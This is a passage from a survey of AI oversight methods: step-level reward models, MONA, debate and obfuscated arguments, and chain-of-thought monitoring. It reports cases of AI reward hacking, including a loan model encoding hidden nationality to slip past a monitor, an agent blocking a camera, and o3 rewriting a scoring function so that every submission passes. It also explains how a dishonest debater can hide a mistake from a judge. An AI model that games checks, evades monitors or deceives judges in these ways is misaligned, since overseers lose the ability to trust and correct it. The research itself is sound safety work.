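| Imitated human solutions; outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated human solutions; process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

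Models trained with outcome supervision got nearly as many final answers right as those trained with process supervision, but their right answers rested on faulty steps much more often. The exception is the model in the third row, which learned from only five examples of human-written steps and still made fairly few such errors. This seems to be because the outcome reward model had partly learned to grade steps. Its scores agreed better with human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be peculiar to their dataset. The step-error figures are also rough, since raters often disagreed. The 3.5 percent figure is the average of 0.5 percent, which counts only errors both raters saw, and 6.5 percent, which counts errors either rater saw.

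Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems, a version of GPT-4, and far more labels (about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions). They mostly showed labelers solutions with wrong answers that their current grader rated highly, since the grader had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. The process reward model chose the right answer from 100 solutions per question on 72.9 percent of 234 recent exam questions, compared with 63.8 percent for an outcome reward model and 61.3 percent for a majority vote.

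The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of the labels. The team therefore used the large process reward model in place of human labelers and trained small graders on identical solutions, varying only the kind of label. The graders trained on step labels did better at every amount of data, probably because most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, and labeling a long solution "wrong" gives little information about where the mistake is.

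Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were weak by today's standards. Lightman and colleagues also measured success by final answers, so their main result was that grading steps is a good way to get answers right. They used the grader only to choose among finished solutions. Training the model that writes the solutions to score well with the grader turns out to be a much harder test, and they did not try it.

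### Labels that come from the final answer

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers have replaced them with an automatic estimate. A model completes the solution from a given step several times, often eight. If any completion reaches the right final answer, the step counts as correct.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, explain why this misleads. A model that continues from a wrong step may make a second mistake that cancels the first, or go back and repair it. After the faulty line 5x = 6x − 7 above, one of eight completions might well expand the brackets again and arrive at 14, and the faulty line would then count as correct. On a hard problem, all eight completions from a correct step may fail. This is a failure of specification, because the label measures how likely a step is to lead to the right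 answer, when people wanted to know whether the step was correct.

The Alibaba team trained graders on labels from three sources and tested each grader in two ways. In the first test, the grader had to find the first error in a solution or report that there was none, and its score balanced accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. In the second, the grader chose one of eight solutions, and its score was how often the chosen solution had the right final answer.

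| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error | Right answer when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the solution | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The graders' ranking reverses from one test to the other. The second test doesn't penalize a grader for accepting bad reasoning behind a right answer, and a stricter grader may score lower because it rejects such solutions. Differences on that test were small, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2 percent, higher than all three graders. Zhang and colleagues also found that four publicly available process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions. Because the lowest score largely determines which solution is chosen, these models had come to grade outcomes. The team got much better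 results by keeping only the training samples on which the automatic estimate and a language-model judge agreed about where the error was.

The first test in the table is *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which people with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest error. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that solutions with right final answers were more likely to contain an error when the problems were harder. The share with an error was 3.5 percent for grade-school problems, 18.8 and 32.2 percent for two sets of competition problems, and 51.8 percent for the hardest set. Those solutions came from open models of 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but they show that a right answer may be only weak evidence that the steps before it are correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers a conjecture about the cause: if training rewards only the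 final answer, then guessing an answer and testing it always earns more reward than giving up, and it earns the same reward as a real derivation.

Even the experts found it hard to label steps. Zheng and colleagues required three of at most five annotators to agree, and discarded about 30 percent of the solutions. They marked only the first error because labels for steps after it are ambiguous. If a step finds x = 2 where x should be 3, the next step may do correct algebra on the wrong number, and it is unclear whether to call that step correct.

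### Whether a learned grader is sound

A kernel applies fixed rules, while a reward model has learned from examples what good steps tend to look like, so it can pass a bad step that looks good. In one problem that Lightman and colleagues report, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up the same. The reward model accepted a solution that counted five favorable cases out of 30, one for each color. There are actually ten, because Bob has two balls of the color Alice gave him and can return either one, so the probability is 1/3.

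Such errors matter more when a model trains against the grader, because training then works as a search for whatever the grader overrates. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested this on competition problems. The trained models earned rewards above 0.9, close to the maximum, but fewer than 4 percent of their answers were right. Changes of style accounted for 43 percent of the gain in reward. The paper concludes that current process reward models are "fluency detectors". In the Collatz "disproof", a search similarly found the gaps in two kernels, but a gap in a kernel is a specific bug that someone can fix in an hour. *VeriGate* (2026) concludes that developers should use step scores alongside a reliable check of the final answer, not in place of it.

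However, research problems have no answer key, and proofs have no final answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a grader that reads a whole proof, lists the problems it finds, and gives a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. The grader earned more reward the closer its score came to the one experts had given the same proof. But it could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors that justified it. The team therefore trained a second model, a "meta-verifier", to judge whether the listed errors were real, and multiplied the grader's reward by that judgment. By the meta-verifier's own estimate, the average quality of the error lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

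The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess them. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. A worthless proof therefore earned 0.24 if the self-assessment described its faults accurately, and nothing if it called the proof perfect. A complete proof correctly described as complete earned 1. For the hardest problems, the system kept revising a proof until it passed 64 separate checks. Human experts then confirmed full solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave the system 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

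This arrangement combines reading the whole proof with checking particular places. It works because a second reader knows where to look when an error is reported, and judging a reported error is easier than finding it. When no errors are reported, the second reader has no particular place to check, so Shao and colleagues could only repeat the search many times. Repeated runs of one model probably miss some of the same errors, as repeated runs of one program do.

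Formal tools may help make graders more reliable. *ProofGap* (2026) describes a method called FoVer, which uses these tools to label reasoning steps automatically. The labels are as reliable as the tools, but a grader trained on them can still make mistakes.

### Checking parts or reading the whole

In 2026 several teams tested whether a language model finds more errors in a proof by checking it in parts or by reading it all at once. The most careful comparison is in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, by Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford (2026). In their method, a model rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary prose. The model then checks each module separately, given only that module and the statements it relies on.

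In one example, a lemma establishes that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later step treats this as meaning that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the lemma but not the later claim. The change is obvious when the two statements are side by side, but a reader of a long proof can easily miss it.

On competition proofs, reading the whole proof and checking it module by module each found about 90 percent of the errors, but the modular method gave fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, the modular method found considerably more of the errors, again with fewer false alarms. Its advantage was probably larger there because the papers are longer, and language models do worse when they have to process more text at once.

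The method also forbids circular dependencies between modules and requires a module that uses an earlier result to first establish that result's premises. But the rewritten version that gets checked may differ from the original, which is the problem Bastounis and colleagues raised about Lean. Barkallah and colleagues have a model compare the two versions and repair discrepancies, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

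Strict checking of steps can also reject good proofs. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested both approaches on 21 research-level proofs, ten of them invalid. When the model read each proof as a whole, it caught eight of the ten. The two it missed contained false mathematics that was unfamiliar to the model and looked rigorous. When the model had to spell out every step and prove or cite every outside result, it caught all ten but failed to verify three of the eleven valid proofs. One of those three relied on specialists' unstated convention that a certain kind of group consists of matrices. The sample is very small and Sun chose it to be difficult, so the counts show the direction of the trade-off better than its size.

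Checking steps seems to add much less when the task is only to get an answer right. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) built a system that rewrites a solution as steps and then either certifies the answer or declines to answer. On hard science questions, certification raised the share of right answers by 31 percentage points, but the system certified only 35 percent of attempts. Overall, 87.6 percent of certified answers were right. With the same amount of generated text, a simpler method that answers only when many separate attempts agree reached 82.9 percent at 35 percent coverage, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

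An argument can be incomplete even when every step is correct. *LeanSide* (2026) reports that experts reviewed by hand 137 proofs written in ordinary language during user studies. In 24 of them, every step was correct but the proof was incomplete. A person who solves x² = 4 by finding x = 2 and confirming it by substitution has made no false step but has missed −2. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a system gave a range from −1 to 1 when the true range was from 0 to 1. Checks on the individual steps could not detect the error, but a check of the final result did. The same system, which divided each problem into parts and combined the results, solved 13 to 16 of 20 problems in each of three runs, while the language model on its own solved all 20 every time. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) mentions that rewarding steps one at a time can also have a side effect.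 Models may write needlessly long chains of reasoning unless there is some constraint on the whole.

### The case for supervising process

So far process supervision has been a way to improve models' mathematics, but Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organization Ought (2022) argued for it on safety grounds. People often cannot measure the outcome they care about, such as whether a policy will be good for the world in thirty years, so developers train on something measurable instead. A capable enough system will eventually find unwanted ways to score well on that measure, for instance by interfering with the sensors. If people reward a system for following a procedure they understand, it has no outcome measure to game.

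Their example of trusting a system before seeing its results is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers could not test a series of telescopes and keep the ones that worked, but they expected this one to deploy because they understood each module and how the modules fitted together. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them can define the question, search for studies, discard those that are badly designed or about the wrong people, and combine the rest. An AI system could do each part, and a person could judge each part without waiting years for the result.

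The argument depends on dividing a long task into parts that make sense separately, which the Ought essay calls the fundamental problem. The essay also acknowledges a strong pressure against such division, because a developer can nearly always improve a given measure by adjusting all the parts together. The parts then gradually lose their separate meanings, as had already happened in vision and language systems.

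Later results support both sides. Lightman and colleagues found that step labels produced better answers, so the safer method did not reduce performance, at least in mathematics. But Shao and colleagues report that rewarding correct final answers took language models from poor to near-perfect scores on some mathematics competitions within a year. Outcome supervision is inexpensive and hard to outperform where a reliable answer key exists, but the safety argument is about tasks without one.

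### Harmful plans made of acceptable steps

The argument has a gap even if every grade is right. Suppose an AI system writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The tests are correct but cover only trivial cases, and the program passes them all. A grader might reasonably accept each action, yet the program does not work and the tests do not reveal it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this a *multi-step reward hack*, in which the system earns a high reward through an undesirable strategy that requires at least two steps.

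Grading each step does not prevent such strategies, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from all the steps. Suppose careful tests and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, and the program then earns 0.6 if the tests were careful and 1.0 if they were trivial. The totals are 1.5 and 1.9, so training favors trivial tests even though no grader preferred them.

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", breaks this connection by adjusting each action only according to the reward for that action. In the example, the two rewards being compared are both 0.9, so training does not push the system toward trivial tests. Considering only immediate results would make the system of little use for long tasks, so the reward also includes an overseer's advance judgment of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn long plans, but only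 if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

- *Writing tests, then code.* With ordinary training, a small Gemini model learned to write trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA version had a lower measured reward and wrote better programs.
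- *Deciding on loans.* The model summarized an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The team built the data so that nationality predicted the "right" decision perfectly, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. A Welsh teacher had "a very low debt-to-income ratio", while for an English teacher with the same figures the summary warned of an extremely low margin. MONA scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality.
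- *Pushing boxes.* In a simple grid world, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera was supposed to end the task after one. Agents trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two. The MONA agent pushed in one.

The loan case is also a failure of faithfulness. The stated reasons passed the monitor, but their wording carried the information that decided the case. A step grader evaluates only the text a model writes, which may not reflect the computation behind its answer.

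MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. The team tried scoring each loan summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and measuring how well it turned out. The summaries began to convey nationality again, because doing so led to better scores. The overseer has to judge whether a step looks good without seeing its results. Relying on skilled forecasters can also fail. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward, and so lead the overseer to approve a trick the overseer had missed.

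MONA only partly solves the problem of composition. It removes a training incentive for harmful combinations of steps, but it does not show that approved steps add up to something good. A model may have learned a harmful strategy elsewhere, or approved steps may combine badly by accident. MONA also does not prevent a single bad action that earns a high reward, such as writing a program that looks up the expected test results instead of solving the problem, and it leaves the system with an incentive to mislead the overseer. Developers can make steps smaller so that each is easier to judge, but the overseer's judgment still has to be sound. The experiments were modest, since both language-model settings had only two steps.

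MONA's drawback is that the system will not learn good strategies that the overseer cannot appreciate. In its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer scoring moves in advance would have marked it down, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. For this reason they did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could still mostly catch and correct. A MONA overseer also needs to understand more than a line-by-line verifier does, because judging how useful a step will be later requires some grasp of the plan.

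## Debate: judging a long argument by examining a small part of it

Process supervision needs a reliable grade for every step, but nobody can read every step of a very long argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that a human judge read only a small part and let two competing AI models choose it. Each model argues for its own answer and tries to win by pointing the judge to a mistake in the other's case.

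Suppose a model gives an argument of 10,000 steps that all have to be right, and one is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 0.1 percent chance of finding the mistake. To have a 99 percent chance, the judge would have to check 9,900 steps. But if an opponent knows where the mistake is and points to it, the judge only has to check that step. Most of the later work on debate is about what happens when the opponent doesn't know where the mistake is.

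### One path through the argument

In the original game, two models see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a person picks as the winner the model that said the most true and useful things. Developers would train the models by having them play against each other many times, much as AlphaZero learned Go. Once the models have learned to give honest answers, users can read the answer without the debate.

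Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. One model, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time. A full comparison of the destinations would be a tree of every point and counterpoint, and the debate follows a single path through it. If both models choose their best replies, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

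Halving shows how short the path can be. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six.

1. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half. She says four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows that the second number is wrong and chooses that half.
2. Alice says that there is one prime from 9 to 12 and that there are two from 13 to 16. Bob chooses 13 to 16.
3. Alice says that there is one prime in 13 and 14, and one in 15 and 16. Bob chooses 15 and 16.
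4. Alice has to say which of these is prime, and she says 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses.

The judge only had to add small numbers and test one number at the end. For the 10,000-step argument, Alice would say what she had established by the halfway point, and Bob would say which half contained the mistake. They would then repeat this on the half Bob chose, reaching a single step after fourteen rounds.

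In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, even a judge who can do only fast computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues presented this as an analogy, not a forecast, because no real system plays perfectly. They ran a small experiment in which two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge who could see nothing else. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

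The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the example, this holds for Bob only because he can count the primes in each half himself.

### Mistakes that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people played the game. The debaters argued about physics questions in front of judges hired online. The judges had to pass a short test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument but not answer the question themselves.

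Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the team changed the rules in response. Some debaters used a word ambiguously and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To expose inconsistent answers, the team let opponents cross-examine a copy of the debater (or, for human debaters, a teammate) who had not seen the later part of the debate. Others made only true claims that together gave a false impression, so the team added a check on composition by letting debaters dispute whether the claims supported the answer.

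The team could not solve the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can support a false answer with a long argument whose steps are nearly all true, and neither debater knows which step is false.

A standard physics puzzle shows how an obfuscated argument differs from an ordinary bad one. A ball on a string circles a thick, fixed pole, without gravity or friction, and the string winds around the pole. The ball's speed stays the same as the string gets shorter, because the string always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion. Someone might argue that the ball speeds up because it keeps its angular momentum about the center of the pole, and with the same angular momentum on a shorter string it must move faster. A physicist can find the false claim, which is that the ball keeps its angular momentum. The string pulls toward the point where it leaves the pole's surface, not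 toward the center, so it reduces the angular momentum. An obfuscated argument would instead contain dozens of smaller claims, chosen so that knowing the right answer does not help the physicist find the false one.

Barnes and Christiano drew such arguments as trees for questions about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In one tree, the wrong answer "It speeds up" rests on two subquestions, which split further. Nobody could tell at the early branches which half contained the mistake, and the only evident way to find it was to examine every node. They believed they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied. However, they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes, so the evidence comes from a small group of skilled debaters.

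### How to hide a mistake from yourself

Someone can know an argument is wrong without being able to say where, and similar cases are common with numbers. If 91 were prime, 2 to the power 90 would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Similar tests quickly show that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is not prime, although it was designed to be extremely hard to factor.

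A dishonest debater can claim that RSA-2048 is prime by choosing some number X and saying that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to be sure which one. Barnes and Christiano did not think this argument would fool a good judge, since the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They were more worried about arguments with no such obvious sign of a flaw.

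They also give a general recipe, which is easiest to see in logic. Let F be a false claim, and let A be a claim to which both debaters assign probability one half. The dishonest debater asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false: the first if A is false, and the second if A is true. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, using two more uncertain claims, B and C.

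| If the facts are | The only false assertion is |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | If B, then A |
| A false, B false | If "if B, then A", then A |
| A true, C true | If C, then "if A, then F" |
| A true, C false | If "if C, then 'if A, then F'", then "if A, then F" |

The four assertions together imply F, and each has a 75 percent chance of being true. Each further round doubles the number of assertions and still leaves exactly one false. After fourteen rounds there are 16,384 assertions, and the dishonest debater doesn't know which one is false either.

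The method is less exact in an ordinary debate. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and sounds like something an honest person would say. After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

### Two debates that look the same

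An honest opponent of such an argument can say only that it contains a mistake somewhere and that any particular step has a small chance of being the mistaken one. But a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. Here are the two situations for an argument of 10,000 steps.

| | Flawed argument, honest opponent | Sound argument, dishonest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent knows that | One step is wrong, but not which | The conclusion is right |
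| The opponent tells the judge that | One step is wrong, but not which | One step is wrong, but not which |
| Chance that ten random checks find no mistake | 99.9% | 100% |

If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, ten successful checks raise the probability that it is sound from 50 percent to about 50.03 percent. Requiring the opponent to locate the mistake or lose would let obfuscated arguments win, but accepting the opponent's general doubt would defeat every long argument, including the sound ones.

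The physics debates had the same difficulty. In two partly drawn trees for correct answers, each with about 30 nodes, the largest disagreement at any end point was between probabilities of 96 percent and about 100 percent. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

Barnes and Christiano looked for some other sign of dishonesty. Obfuscated arguments are long and depend on every step, but the same is true of many honest arguments. They also differ from the reasons that led the debater to the answer, but honest experts often have to argue this way too. An expert may know the answer from experience or a feel for the subject, and has to construct a different argument for someone who lacks both. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can be justifiably 90 percent sure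 of an answer much more often than they can write an argument that meets that standard and that a layperson could check.

A mathematician who notices that a proof would also prove something false can reject it without finding the faulty step. This works because other mathematicians can understand the objection. In these debates, the honest expert often has an equally good reason to reject the whole argument, but the judge cannot understand that reason and can only check individual steps.

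Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a single mistake, or robust enough that a few mistakes would not overturn it. They thought many important decisions lack such an argument.

### Proofs that spread their mistakes

For formal proofs, computer scientists can avoid this problem by using a *probabilistically checkable proof*, which is written so that a checker can read a few randomly chosen bits and reject any false proof with at least a fixed probability. The PCP theorem, proved in the 1990s, shows that every formal proof can be written this way and that the number of bits to read does not grow with the length of the proof.

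As a simplified example, suppose a proof is a list of 10,000 numbers in which each number after the second must be the sum of the previous two. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by the prime 1,000,003.

1. Some polynomial P of degree at most 9,999 has P(1) equal to the first number, P(2) equal to the second, and so on. The rewritten proof lists P at all 1,000,003 possible points, not just the first 10,000.
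2. Let C(x) = P(x) − P(x − 1) − P(x − 2). If every step is right, C is zero at 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 10,000.
3. Let Z(x) be the product (x − 3)(x − 4)…(x − 10,000), which is zero at exactly those points. If every step is right, then C = Z × Q for some polynomial Q of degree at most 1, and the proof lists Q as well.
4. If even one step is wrong, C is not zero at that point but Z is, so no Q can make the equation true. The two sides are then different polynomials of degree at most 9,999, which can agree at no more than 9,999 points.

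A checker who picks a random x, reads three values of P and one of Q, and tests the equation will therefore find the mistake more than 99 percent of the time. In the original list, ten random checks would find it with probability 0.1 percent. (A cheat could list values that don't come from such polynomials, so a complete system needs another random test for that.)

This works because the rule for a correct step is an equation, which can also be evaluated at points that are not steps. The list has only 10,000 entries, but the checker will usually pick a point outside it, such as x = 500,000. The method doesn't work for a contract with 10,000 clauses where the rule is that each clause must be fair. A person can judge clause 4,817, but there is no clause 500,000, and no formula for fairness that could be evaluated at that point.

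Someone could first translate an informal argument into a formal one, but a person would then have to check the translation, as with Lean versions of written proofs.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) describe the obstacle more generally. They treat human judgment as an *oracle*, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. Other researchers have proved that no efficient method of this kind, with a single untrusted prover, works for every computation that relies on an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer, the checker has to check them all. Debate avoids this limit by adding a second model that can point to a wrong answer, provided it can find one.

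### Writing out every step

One remedy is to make sure the opponent can always find the mistake. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, does this by requiring the first model to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge, including a prediction of what a person would say about each one. The second model checks every step and points to one it thinks is wrong, and the person then judges that step.

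In the 10,000-step example, the opponent can find the mistake because it reads every step and each step is simple, while the person reads only one. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument is, so reading a few sentences of a contract could be enough to give feedback on all of it. According to Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, the honest model's work grows slightly faster than the number of steps T, roughly as T log T, even if the dishonest model uses far more computing power. They extended the method to human judgments that vary at random, and formalized the main theorem for that case in Lean.

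The method assumes that the full argument is short enough for a model to write. For software, the argument would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The method does not help with knowledge that a model has in compressed form, like an expert's feel for physics, if spelling it out would take more steps than anyone can produce.

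### Putting a probability on every claim

In the other main remedy, the models still write out only one path through the argument, but the opponent no longer has to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two models different jobs. The *prover* splits a claim into subclaims, and the *estimator* only assigns probabilities to them. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

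Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. In the original game, an opponent that picked one to attack would pick a true one nine times out of ten. The estimator can instead give each subclaim a probability of 90 percent. It can still reject the main claim by assigning zero probability to all ten being true.

The prover now has to find an error in the probabilities. Suppose it picks a subclaim at random, bets that 90 percent is too low, and then learns whether the subclaim is true. It gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average it gains nothing. The real game has several rounds and more complicated rewards, but there too the prover cannot gain from hiding a mistake that neither model can find.

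This is a problem for honest provers. If a sound argument has 10,000 steps, an estimator that wrongly rejects its conclusion can assume that exactly one step is false and give each step a 99.99 percent chance of being true. The honest prover knows that every step is true, but it can gain only 0.0001 by saying so about any one of them.

The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only *stable* arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. An argument in which all 10,000 steps must hold has a ρ of 10,000, because a 0.0001 chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false.

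Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the question of whether most studies support a drug. If 400 out of 600 do, flaws would have to overturn 100 of those 400 to eliminate the majority. An estimator that rejected the conclusion would therefore have to give each favorable study about a 25 percent chance of being wrong. In this example ρ is only 4, and an honest prover could easily exploit an error that large.

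If the prover has no stable argument for a true claim, it will on average lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this an error on the side of safety, because the game cannot distinguish true conclusions from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable. That seems right, but it also means the method defeats obfuscated arguments partly by rejecting sound arguments that resemble them. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example, since one bad step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future versions might require a Lean proof for each mathematical subclaim and use debate for questions of evidence.

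The theory has other limits. The estimator may need much more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so in practice each claim has to be split into only a few subclaims. The theorem also establishes only that a good estimator exists. The procedure in its proof requires the right answers in advance, so nobody can run it, and developers would have to hope that training produces an equally good estimator.

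The main theorem was wrong at first because the definition of stability used conditional probabilities instead of the probability of each subclaim on its own. Three other researchers found and fixed the mistake and became coauthors of the corrected July 2026 version.

### Spot checks without an opponent

Chen and colleagues try to do without the second model because they doubt that developers can rely on having two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They require the computation to be *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgments are wrong.

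Suppose the conclusion would change only if more than 1,000 of the 10,000 steps were wrong. If the conclusion is false, ten random checks find a wrong step at least 65 percent of the time, and 44 checks find one 99 percent of the time. The method's cryptography ensures that the steps the model shows are the ones its result depends on, so the model can't produce a separate, clean set of answers for inspection. Ordinary spot checks don't guarantee this faithfulness.

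Chen and colleagues argue that human judgment is too unreliable for anyone to trust a result that depends on every answer being correct. They suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority view. This helps if people make mistakes independently, but not if they share a misconception. The method also requires the checker to have a description of the computation, so it does not yet apply to tasks that people don't know how to do. Chen and colleagues have not tested it in practice.

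### Experiments with models and judges

Experiments have mostly used language models as debaters, and often as judges. A related line of work trained models to write solutions that are easier to check. In the *prover-verifier games* of Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI in 2024, a strong model alternated between writing correct solutions and deliberately wrong ones that looked convincing, while a weaker model learned to tell them apart. The correct solutions also became easier for people to check. The *self-proving models* that Noga Amit and colleagues described the same year replace the learned verifier with a fixed checking procedure. The model learns to prove to it that each answer is correct, but this works only for problems that already have such a procedure.

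Early results on debate were mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) notes that debates between people and between models without special training had given promising results, but that an earlier attempt to train models for debate had not made judges significantly more accurate. The paper reports that training models through self-play did improve judges' accuracy.

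More recent work compares debate with simpler kinds of supervision, usually *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate did better than consultancy in tests on code, logic and mathematics, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was above that level when it judged debates by Opus 4.6. Debate can reduce how much a judge has to examine, but the judge must still be able to assess what remains.

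*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, on a Google DeepMind alignment blog, tested whether debate is safer to train against. When a single model trained to please a model judge on mathematics problems, the judge's scores kept rising, but the share of right answers soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced this effect, which is encouraging because learned graders of reasoning steps fail in much the same way when models train against them. But the researchers could see the failure because the problems had known answers, and debate is meant for problems without known answers.

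Prover-estimator debate did badly in its first full test. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model to debate questions about long passages of text, with larger models giving the final verdicts. The copies either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behavior, rather than learning to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory, which describes the best strategies, and training, which may never find them. The theory leaves that gap open, but the experiment is weak evidence that it explains the failure, because the model was tiny by current standards and the prover received at most about 20 updates. The estimator also learned from the larger models' verdicts instead of the rewards in the theory.

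None of these experiments shows how often obfuscated arguments arise when strong models train to win debates. To find out, researchers would need questions whose answers they know, debaters skilled enough to make arguments with mistakes that even they cannot find, and judges who cannot work out the answers alone.

A more modest use of the same idea is already practical. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ranks language models on mathematics questions that the models write for one another. An answer counts as correct unless another model identifies a specific error in it and the judges uphold the objection. People rule only on objections that a panel of models disagrees about, and they never have to certify a whole solution. The rankings of eight models were stable and agreed well with those from ordinary benchmarks.

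Marro and colleagues state that surviving criticism does not show that an answer is right. An answer with a mistake that no critic can find will count as correct. A ranking can still be useful with some of these errors because it averages over many questions, but averaging doesn't help someone who has to act on a single answer.

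## Chain-of-thought monitoring: reading what a model writes as it reasons

Process supervision and debate are ways to check whether an argument is right. A company that lets an AI agent work unattended on its software also has to worry that the agent might cheat on a task, or take a step nobody authorized, and then report that all went well. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers read this text, the chain of thought, for signs of misconduct. A reader can often recognize a plan to fake an answer without knowing the right one. But the text is good evidence only if it reflects how the model reached its decision. The main difficulty with this kind of monitoring is therefore faithfulness, which hardly matters for a mathematical proof.

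### How a monitor works

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads the chain of thought along with other relevant information and flags anything suspicious. The monitor is usually another language model instructed what to look for. When it flags something, the developer can block the action, replace it with a safer one, or examine the case more closely.

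*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) gives an example in which OpenAI's model o3 had to build a system that solved a programming contest problem. The model found that its code shared a library with the grading program, and it changed the scoring function so that every submission passed. In its chain of thought it wrote that "the official scorer will believe every submission is correct". Every model that Hall and Thompson asked to review the record recognized this as cheating.

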